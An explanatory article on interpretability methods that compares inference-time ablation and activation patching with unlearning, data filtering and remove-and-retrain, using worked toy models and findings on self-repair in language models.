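# Ablating a capability at inference and removing it by training: what each shows about how a model computes

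## What ablation, patching and unlearning change in a network

Ablation and unlearning are two ways of removing something from a neural network, either to find out how it works or to make it safer. In ablation, a researcher switches off one internal part of a trained network while it processes an input, and looks at what goes wrong. In unlearning, a researcher trains the network further until it no longer shows some piece of knowledge or some skill. Researchers can also keep the relevant material out of the training data, so that the skill never forms. Papers tend to describe all three in the same causal terms, calling whatever is missing "necessary" for a behaviour. But ablation leaves the rest of the network as it was after training, whereas unlearning resumes training, which can change any part of the network.

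### From training data to an output

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training aims to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's weights are its learned parameters, millions or billions of numbers that begin as random values. At each step of gradient descent, a program called the optimiser runs some text through the model, computes the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Nobody assigns jobs to particular weights. Training can produce any arrangement of weights that lowers the loss, and if one is blocked, training tends to reach another if there is one.

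After training, a network uses the same weights for every input. Its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output and discards after the run, change with the input. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 3. For the input 2, it computes the activation 6. Someone who wants the output to be 0 can overwrite the 6, which affects only this run, or change the weight to 0, which affects every run until someone changes it back.

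Most language models are transformers. The usual way of describing them, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues summarise in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), treats the model as a running total. Each token becomes a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers with two blocks in each. The attention block consists of several attention heads side by side. A head computes how much to draw from each position in the text so far, combines information from those positions in that proportion, and outputs a vector. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies by a second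 matrix. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

x_mid = x_in + (sum of the heads' outputs)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so removing one head drops one term from a sum. Later layers still receive a vector of the right shape, but their outputs change because their input has changed. The measured effect of removing a head therefore includes these downstream changes.

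Each method of removal acts at a different point between the training data and the output.

| Method | What changes | For how long | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | The activation of a chosen component | One run | All weights |
| Activation patching | Chosen activations, which take values from a run on another input | One run | All weights |
| Direct weight editing | Chosen weights | Usually until someone restores them | All other weights |
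| Unlearning by fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Until further training undoes it | The architecture, and such behaviour as the new objective protects |
| A different objective from the start | What counts as a low loss, and so all that the model learns | The life of the model | The data and the architecture |
| Data filtering | The training text, and so all that the model learns | The life of the model | The objective and the architecture |

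### Changing the activations of one run

An intervention, written do(h = value), sets an activation h to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation respond as it normally would. The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference; the philosopher James Woodward sets further conditions for what counts as an intervention. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in this language, partly because it makes the claims narrower. On their account, an ablation supports a claim about how a particular edit affects a particular measure on a particular set of prompts, but does not by itself show that the component is *the* mechanism of the behaviour.

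Ablation replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call it total ablation when the replacement is statistically independent of the input, as it is in all three standard versions. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the value it took on another, randomly drawn input.

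Zero, mean and resample ablation are not interchangeable. Suppose a head's output is always close to 5 and varies slightly with the text. Zero ablation removes the 5 along with the variation, so later layers receive totals unlike those they were trained on. Mean and resample ablation keep the 5. More generally, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve information that is constant across them. The choice of inputs therefore matters, since averaging over addition problems alone leaves in place whatever the head contributes to all addition problems. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements, and the results can differ in a nonlinear network.

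Li and Janson give two reasons why performance falls after an ablation. The replacement deletes information that later layers needed. It can also give those layers misleading values, as if the input were a different one or unlike anything in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To isolate the effect of deletion, they used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and compared it with the usual replacements. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the extra loss under the best constant was 33.0% of the extra loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. The best constant carries no more information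 about the input than a zero does, so for a typical component on this task, most of the damage from zero ablation came from the zero itself and little from the missing information. A big drop in performance may therefore overstate how much a head contributes. The metric and the reference inputs also affect the result, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave all of these choices implicit.

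Activation patching replaces a model's activations with ones from a run that the researcher has chosen deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, for example, the output of one MLP block with the saved value. The researcher checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris, then repeats the test on the next block. Both prompts are in English and both ask where a landmark is, so a shift suggests that the patched activations carry information about which landmark it is. Ablating the block could also disturb information about the language and the question.

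Activations can be copied in either direction. Copying them from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying the original activations into a run on the altered prompt tests whether they suffice to restore it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) assigns necessity to ablation and sufficiency to patching, but patching can test both. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the answer, overwriting one leaves the output intact, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither is necessary. Some papers count ablation as a form of patching, while *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to reserve "patching" for values that come from a run on another input.

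### Changing the weights

Weights can change without any training. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) tested the heads of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, by setting all the parameters of one head to zero. The head then outputs zero on every input, so in any given run this is equivalent to zero ablation. A weight change can even last for only one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices into components and requires that, on each input, any combination of the unimportant ones can be ablated without changing the output. Whether an intervention changes activations or weights is therefore less important than it looks. In these cases the researcher makes the change and no training follows. Much the same is true of methods that edit a stored fact by computing a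 new value for one weight matrix.

With fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, the optimiser makes the change. For unlearning, the researcher supplies a forget set (examples of what the model should lose) and a retain set (examples of what it should keep). The general objective, as *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives it, is to choose the weights θ that minimise

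forget loss(θ) + λ · retain loss(θ)

where λ sets how much the retained abilities count. Methods differ mainly in the forget term. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three. Gradient Difference takes the ordinary loss on the forget examples and pushes it up instead of down. Maximizing Entropy trains the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability on those examples. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning pushes the activations at certain layers towards a random direction. Although that last objective mentions activations, what it changes is the weights, and through them the activations of every later run. None of the three says whether the old computation should disappear or merely stop short of the output.

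The usual standard for successful unlearning is a model that was never trained on the data to be removed. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing A(D_r), the weights that result from running the training procedure A from scratch on D_r, the training set without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every removal request takes too much compute, so practical methods try to approximate the result. Researchers can also use a model retrained this way as a reference for evaluating those approximations.

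### Changing what training has to work with

Data filtering builds a model of this sort on purpose. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to find medical content in a large corpus of educational web text, filtered it out, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Some runs filtered whole documents and others filtered single tokens. Token filtering either replaced each medical token with a placeholder or used loss masking, in which the model still receives the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Such models can still learn from medical text that the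 classifier misses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied filtering to models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to train the missing knowledge back in with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

A researcher can also leave the data alone and add a term to the objective that penalises some internal pattern, so that gradient descent has to lower the loss without it. Another option is to delete part of the architecture and train the rest. Engineers call this an ablation too, so the word has two meanings. *FADO* (2026), which describes a network that takes in tables of data, reports both kinds. It retrained the network from scratch without the signal that marks which column is the target, and the network learned nothing. As the paper notes, this did not settle how the finished network found the target, since it might have relied on the column's fixed position. *FADO* therefore also fed false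 markers to the finished network without changing its weights. Accuracy collapsed, and the paper concluded that the trained model does use the marker.

Ablation is also possible during training. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a single-author preprint, studies a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from texts warning against it. Holding a few internal features at zero during generation left the behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The author attributes the failure during generation to redundant pathways that made up for the missing features within each run. That may be right, but the successful condition both added training and changed when the ablation was applied, so comparing the two figures cannot separate the effects of these changes.

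### Components and capabilities

Ablation requires knowing where in the network to intervene. A component such as an attention head can be located by its layer and number, but a capability such as arithmetic can only be specified by examples and a way of scoring the answers. Unlearning relies on examples, and Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect determines the boundary of what is to be forgotten. The capability that the examples specify may not have its own location in the network.

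The components that matter most for a task often seem not to be specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models, then set each task's components to zero. Zeroing another task's components reduced accuracy on a task about as much as zeroing its own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one method of selecting components and 5.4 under another. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Addition was a partial exception. Zeroing the components that were in its set but not in the other task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

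Different arithmetic operations share only some of their components inside these models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found three heads in Llama3-8B that serve all four operations, and others that matter for particular ones. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that in GPT-J, an older open model, recovering more than 80% of the effect of patching all 448 heads required patching 20 of them.

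When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn, accuracy on two-digit arithmetic fell by two points or less for 976 of them. Zeroing head 22 in layer 17 lowered accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, but on multiplication only from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on all four operations and then had it unlearn multiplication and division. After unlearning with the entropy method, it still got 80% of additions and subtractions right, but only 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. These two kinds of failure may not show the same thing about how a model does arithmetic. Zeroing a head in Llama-7B leaves all the other weights unchanged, and restoring the head immediately restores the score. Unlearning may change any weight, and the 1.3% score doesn't show whether the model has lost its method of multiplying or still has it but no longer uses it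 to produce the output.

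## Two causal questions and two small worked examples

Zeroing a head and training a model to stop multiplying can both lower a test score, but the two scores come from different comparisons. Training takes data, an objective and a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns a set of weights:

W = Train(data, objective, seed)

With those weights, the finished model computes f(x; W) for an input x. Ablation compares

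f(x; W) with f(x; W, do(h = h0))

where h is an activation and h0 is the value that replaces it. W is the same on both sides. Because zero is an arbitrary choice of h0, Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with averages.

Training-time removal, whether by filtering the data or by changing the objective, compares

f(x; W) with f(x; W′), where W′ = Train(changed data or objective, seed)

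Nothing from W goes into W′. The second model starts from random weights, and the optimiser can use whatever the change has left available. Unlearning is a third comparison:

f(x; W) with f(x; W″), where W″ = FineTune(W, forget set, retain set)

Here the optimiser starts from W and updates it, so the result depends on both what the original model had learned and how further training changed it.

Ablation tests whether a trained model performs worse when a component is switched off. Training a model without the component tests whether the model can still learn the capability. Two toy models, small enough to solve by hand, show that a component can be necessary at inference but not for learning, or the reverse.

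### Example A: an input that training can do without

Let x be a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be 2x. The model receives x twice, as x1 and x2, and computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, which equals (w1 + w2)·x. The mean squared error is therefore (2 − w1 − w2)². Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because their inputs are the same. Starting from zero, it arrives at w1 = w2 = 1, with error 0.

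Setting x1 to zero in the trained model makes the output x. The target is still 2x, so the error is the mean of (2x − x)², which is 1. Zero is both the average of x1 and the constant that gives the lowest error, so mean ablation and optimal ablation also give an error of 1. Resample ablation replaces x1 with an unrelated draw x′, and its error is the mean of (x − x′)², which is 2.

Training again without x1 gives w2 = 2 and error 0. The input x1 is therefore necessary at inference and not necessary for learning.

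A comparison that starts from the trained weights, as unlearning does, falls between these results. Suppose x1 is held at zero and training continues from w2 = 1 on half the squared error. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, w2 equals 2 − e^(−τ) after training time τ, and the error is e^(−2τ). The error falls from 1 at the start to 0.14 at τ = 1 and continues towards 0, so an experimenter could report almost any figure between 1 and 0, depending on when training stopped. After long training, the weights are close to 1 and 2, so restoring x1 gives an output of about 3x and brings the error back near 1. Without any training after the ablation, restoring x1 would have restored the output exactly.

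The ablation result also depends on the particular weights the model has. Any weights w1 and w2 that add up to 2 fit the target perfectly, and zeroing x1 then gives an error of w1². Training that starts from w1 = 1 and w2 = −1 ends at w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, where zeroing x1 gives an error of 4. If the two starting values are swapped, zeroing x1 after training gives an error of 0. Retraining without x1 gives an error of 0 in every case.

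Statisticians have long had both measures. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) calls them dropout, which replaces a feature with its mean in the full model, and retraining, which requires a new model for every feature. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the general result for linear models fitted by least squares. Refitting without a feature raises the mean squared error by the square of the feature's coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being identical, and the target is x1 + x2. Zeroing x1 raises the error by 1, as before. Refitting without x1 raises w2 to 1.9 and the error by 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The two increases in error are equal only when the features are uncorrelated.

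Hooker and Mentch's main objection is that shuffling one feature while leaving the others alone produces inputs that never occur, such as pregnant men, and a flexible model's output on these may be little more than guesswork. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important after shuffling but quite unimportant once they refitted the model on the shuffled data. Unfamiliar inputs explain only part of such disagreements. The model in Example A is linear and does nothing erratic when x1 is zero and x2 is not, yet the two measures still differ, because w2 can change only when the model is refitted.

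### Example B: a term that only training needs

The second model computes u·(v + t)·x, again with target 2x. Training adjusts u and v, which start at 0. The researcher controls t, which stands for some temporary aid early in training. On half the squared error, gradient flow obeys

du/dτ = (v + t)·(2 − u(v + t))

dv/dτ = u·(2 − u(v + t))

With t = 0, both right-hand sides are zero at the start, so neither weight ever changes. The output stays at 0 and the error at 4.

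With t = 1, u begins to grow at a rate of 2, and v follows as soon as u is above zero. To find where they end up, multiply the first equation by u and the second by (v + t). The right-hand sides are now equal, so u² − (v + t)² never changes. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this conservation law for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. At the start the quantity is 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when u(v + 1) = 2, so

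u² − 4/u² = −1, which gives u² = (−1 + √17)/2 = 1.56

and hence u = 1.25, v + 1 = 1.60 and v = 0.60.

Then the researcher sets t to 0. The model now multiplies x by 1.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, and the error jumps to (2 − 0.75)² = 1.56, so at this moment t is necessary at inference. If training continues with t at 0, the conserved quantity is u² − v² = 1.56 − 0.36 = 1.20, and the end point satisfies

u² − 4/u² = 1.20, which gives u² = 2.69

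so u = 1.64 and v = 1.22. Their product is 2 and the error is 0.

Without t, a run from the same starting point would never have left zero, so t mattered during training. No ablation of the finished model could reveal this, because t is already 0 there and setting it to 0 changes nothing.

That last result depends on starting at exactly zero. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes zero as a saddle point from which training cannot start, though a run that begins nearby lingers there and then escapes. By Saxe and colleagues' formula for learning time, a model that starts from u = v = 0.001, with no contribution from t, gets halfway to the target after 3.6 units of training time and within 1% of it after 4.8. Making the starting product uv a thousand times smaller adds only 1.7 units. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general condition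 for this type of saddle, which is that the relevant entries are zero in at least two layers. Setting t to 1 makes one of the two factors nonzero, which is enough for training to start.

Real networks start from small random weights, so an aid like t would more often speed up learning than make it possible. When the length of training is fixed, that speedup can still determine what a model learns. Anyone claiming that something is necessary for learning therefore needs to state the starting weights and the length of training.

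Temporary training conditions can also do lasting harm. Achille (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, gave networks defective input for part of their training and found that the damage to a skill depended on when the deficit began and how long it lasted. Some deficits, such as upside-down images, left no lasting effect. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced much of this in networks without nonlinearities. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found in a toy model that removing a single data point for a short stretch of training can affect the learning of another differently depending on when it is removed.

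### Permanent ablations and removable training

Being temporary is not what makes ablation different from training-time removal. The following argument for this claim is derived from the residual-stream formula and is not a published result.

An attention head i adds O_i·z_i to the residual stream, where z_i is the information that the head has gathered and O_i is its output matrix. The block as a whole also adds a constant vector b, called the bias. Mean ablation of head k replaces O_k·z_k with its average, m:

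x_mid = x_in + (sum of O_i·z_i over the other heads) + m + b

Now change the weights instead. Set O_k to zero and replace b with b + m:

x_mid = x_in + (sum of O_i·z_i over the other heads) + 0 + (b + m)

The two totals are equal, so every later layer receives the same vector in both cases and the outputs agree on every input. The edited model keeps behaving like the ablated one until someone reverses the edit. This works only if m is one fixed vector. If m were a separate average for each position, the model would need a separate bias for each one, and no fixed bias can reproduce resample ablation, where the replacement varies from run to run. A model without biases would need one added.

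The effects of training can be just as temporary. A researcher can freeze W and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to suppress a capability. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the researcher can use the adapter for one input and remove it for the next.

The methods differ in whether learning follows the removal. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model after ablating head k. If the activation stays fixed at m throughout, training cannot bring the head back into use, and other weights have to make up for it. If the ablation is in the weights and those weights are free to change, the model still computes z_k, so the gradient for O_k is generally not zero and the optimiser can rebuild the head. The two versions of the ablated model compute the same function, but they can become different models once training resumes. Other parts of a network can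 also make up for a missing head within a single forward pass; researchers call this self-repair, and it involves no change to the weights. The theory of causation separately treats variables that are held fixed while the rest of a system settles into a new equilibrium.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, amplifying the features two- or fivefold during generation had no more effect than holding them at zero, which fits this division. If the features were driving the behaviour alongside redundant pathways, one might expect amplification to have some effect. The training itself may have caused most of the change in behaviour.

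### Remove and retrain

Researchers first ran the comparison in Example A on a large scale with image pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested methods that score how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's decision. (This is Sara Hooker, not Giles Hooker, the statistician who worked on shuffled features.) The usual test was to grey out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. But a classifier that has never seen grey patches might fail because the patches are unfamiliar, even if the pixels they cover are unimportant.

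Their alternative, Remove and Retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and score every pixel of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers with the same architecture on the altered images, starting from random weights. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
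4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the scores.

The experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs) and two smaller datasets. The most useful comparison here is with randomly chosen pixels. The original classifier's accuracy was 76.68% on intact ImageNet images and 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were greyed out. Classifiers trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. The original classifier therefore depended on the missing pixels, at least when they were replaced with grey, but classifiers trained without them were about 13 percentage points less accurate than the original was on intact images.

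Three widely used scoring methods, including the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, appeared to work only when the classifier was not retrained. After retraining, removing the 90% of pixels they ranked highest left accuracy between 66.75% and 70.38%, which was higher than after removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better. With one of them, VarGrad, applied to plain gradients, accuracy fell to 10.41%.

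The gap between 0.5% and 63.53% mixes two effects. Retraining gets a classifier used to grey patches and also lets it learn to use pixels the original ignored. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to separate these effects. It reports that a ResNet-50 often labels a partly blacked-out photograph as a crossword or a jigsaw puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of the mask. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches, so it can leave the missing ones out. Retraining on images with half the patches missing made the ResNet much less likely to change its answer when patches were removed, but made little difference to the transformer. For random removals, then, much of the ResNet's collapse probably came from the unfamiliar patches.

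### A test of the model or of the data

ROAR is limited as a test of explanations because the scores describe one classifier and the accuracy comes from another, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach depends on how much the altered images still reveal about the correct label, whether or not the original classifier used that information.

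Hooker and colleagues replied that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence. If new classifiers do worse without certain pixels, those pixels were very likely informative to the original as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the pixels may have been useless or other pixels may carry the same information. In Example A, a method that correctly identifies x1 as half of what the model uses would fail ROAR, because retraining without x1 doesn't reduce accuracy.

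One of Hooker and colleagues' demonstrations shows that the two questions can have different answers. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four contained the signal, and removed the other twelve first. A linear model lost accuracy quickly if they didn't refit it, and lost none if they did. They took the early loss as a failure of testing without retraining, but their formula allows another reading. All 16 features share a strong noise term, so a least-squares model can use the twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four. Removing the twelve would then take away something the model used. After refitting, the model can cancel the noise using only the four.

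Which test to use depends on what someone needs to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion about a related family of scoring methods in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They found that one version worked better for credit risk modelling and another for biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant has reason to ask what the bank's model used, whereas a biologist usually wants to know which genes carry information about a disease, whether or not a particular model used them.

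Later work tried to repair ROAR. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with redundancy. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", hiding "great" barely hurts performance, because a retrained model can rely on "liked". They therefore recalculated the scores after every round of removal and retraining, so that "liked" would be removed next. On one set of medical records, plain gradients passed the test only with this change. Across eight datasets and two architectures, no scoring method was consistently best. Recalculating solves the redundancy problem, but the scores in each later round describe a newly retrained model, which takes the test further from the original one.

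Retrained classifiers can also learn from the mask. If a scoring method greys out the outline of a bird, the classifier can identify the bird from the shape of the greyed-out pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a method called ROAD, which counters this by filling the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. Learning from the mask doesn't explain the 63.53% for random removal, since a random mask has no connection with the label, but it may partly explain the poor results of the gradient methods.

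Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attributed those results partly to negative scores. A patch that counts against "cat" because it looks even more like "dog" gets a negative score, so ROAR leaves it in place, and a retrained classifier can use it to recognise the cat. They proposed keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. Hooker and colleagues had already tried that and found that it barely distinguished one scoring method from another. Cai and colleagues' variant that needs the least compute also fine-tunes only the classifier's last layer instead of retraining the whole model. Because the earlier layers are frozen, the tested model stays closer to the one the scores were computed for, and the optimiser has fewer ways to find substitutes.

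*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) moves the training to before the removal. It fine-tunes a language model with randomly hidden words, then removes words from the same model's input without retraining it. This keeps W fixed during the test, as ablation does, and makes the replacement value more like the inputs the model was trained on. The method only works for models fine-tuned in this way.

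### The same comparison inside a network

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, applied both tests to components instead of inputs. The networks label each position in a stretch of genome by ancestry. They are built from convolutional blocks, which combine information from nearby positions. Later blocks reach further along the sequence than earlier ones. Each block adds its output to a running total, much as in a transformer, so a block can be deleted without choosing a value to replace its output. Tian deleted the long-range blocks from trained networks and also trained networks that never had them. The networks came in five versions that differed only in their normalization layers, which rescale activations using an average and a spread.

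| What the normalization averages over | Accuracy lost by ablation | Accuracy lost by training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Channels at each position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Batch and sequence in training, fixed values afterwards | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| The whole sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Channels and the whole sequence | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

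An average over the whole sequence gives every position a summary of all the others. When labels come in long runs, that summary is nearly all the context a network needs. Deleting the long-range blocks also removes the normalization layers inside them. A network trained without the blocks learns to get the summary from its remaining layers. When no such summary is available, retraining can recover little, so deleting the blocks at inference and training without them reduce performance by nearly the same amount.

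Ablation can also exaggerate a trend. In a milder test, Tian removed only the longest-range blocks from networks that average over the sequence. The ablated networks kept 0.79 of their above-chance accuracy on the easiest task but only 0.28 on the hardest, which would suggest that harder tasks rely much more on long-range blocks. Networks retrained without those blocks kept 0.97 on the easiest task and 0.90 on the hardest.

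Tian writes that ablation overstates the blocks' contribution, by a factor of 16 on real human genomes, but grants that the two methods "answer different questions". The criticism is fair if an engineer wants to know whether the blocks are worth building. It is less fair as a description of the trained network, which does lose about 0.41 of accuracy without them, although that loss comes partly from the normalization inside the blocks and not from their reach. The results come from one author, and with only three seeds per setting, Tian treats the shares of accuracy that survive ablation as orders of magnitude only. But the contrast between the rows is large, and because only the normalization changes between them, it shows the source of the gap more precisely than ROAR could.

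## Switching off attention layers in a trained language model

Tian had to retrain the genome networks before they could work without their long-range blocks. A trained language model can often compensate for a missing attention layer immediately, without retraining, through self-repair. A layer can therefore contribute a lot to an answer even if switching it off barely changes that answer.

### The Hydra effect

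The best-known demonstration is *The Hydra Effect*, by a team at Google DeepMind. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built to the same recipe as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last position in the text, by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They recorded how this changed the logit of the model's top answer, its score before the softmax, and how much every other layer added to that logit before and after the ablation.

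In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the top answer's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the mythical serpent that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Many of the later MLP layers had been pushing the same logit down, and they pushed it down less after the ablation.

Across the whole dataset, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. This figure does not measure the share of answers that stayed correct. Early layers added almost nothing to the logit directly, but ablating them did great damage because later layers depended on them. When one of the last layers was ablated, few layers remained after it to compensate. Compensation tracked the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, where a linear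 fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, and hardly any came from other attention layers contributing more.

### Direct and total effects

The DeepMind team had expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the loss of the layer's own contribution. To see why it often does less, let y be the logit of the answer, h the layer's output and h0 the value that replaces it:

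total effect = y(do(h = h0)) − y

direct effect = y(do(h = h0, all other components = their original outputs)) − y

An ordinary ablation measures a layer's total effect, which includes how later layers respond to the change. The direct effect excludes those responses. It is easy to compute because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Multiplying the layer's output by the final matrix gives its share of the logit, as long as the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, is held fixed.

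Suppose layer A adds 1.0 to the logit, and a later component responds to A by subtracting 0.7.

| | Intact model | A zeroed, the rest held fixed | A zeroed, the rest free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later component | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Logit | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

Switching off A has a direct effect of −1.0 but a total effect of only −0.3, because the later component no longer has A's signal to suppress. No other component has taken over A's function.

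A real backup could produce the same two numbers. If the later component added nothing when A was present and 0.7 when A was missing, and everything else added 9.0, the logits would again be 10.0, 9.0 and 9.7. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what the later component does in the intact model, or holding its output fixed during the ablation.

### Backup heads and suppressors

Researchers had already seen something like the Hydra effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary, John and the apple. Three attention heads in that model, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. The team that first mapped this circuit removed all three and found eight other heads that seemed to replace them. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this replacement in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). With the name movers gone, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57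 logits to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backup heads at their usual outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the increase in those heads was a cause of the repair.

This was one task in one small model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, usually a million tokens. They found self-repair in all of them, mainly for heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very inconsistent. A model could barely compensate for a missing head on one token and do better without it on another.

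They also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of a model where no other head or MLP came afterwards. The cause was the final normalization. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number scales up everything that remains. If k is the old size divided by the new one,

change in logit = (k − 1) · original logit + k · direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and k is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard this figure as rough. Much of the remaining self-repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally suppress the answer, and these sets differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing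 and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that ablation merely releases an opposition that was there all along. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' signal in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, rather than deleting it, and measured the contributions of later components at each step. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would show a flat line followed by a rise. The measured responses were close to straight lines, and lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at the settings in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range.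 Of 81 later components, 52, which they call "counterweights", contributed more as the signal weakened, and 16 contributed less.

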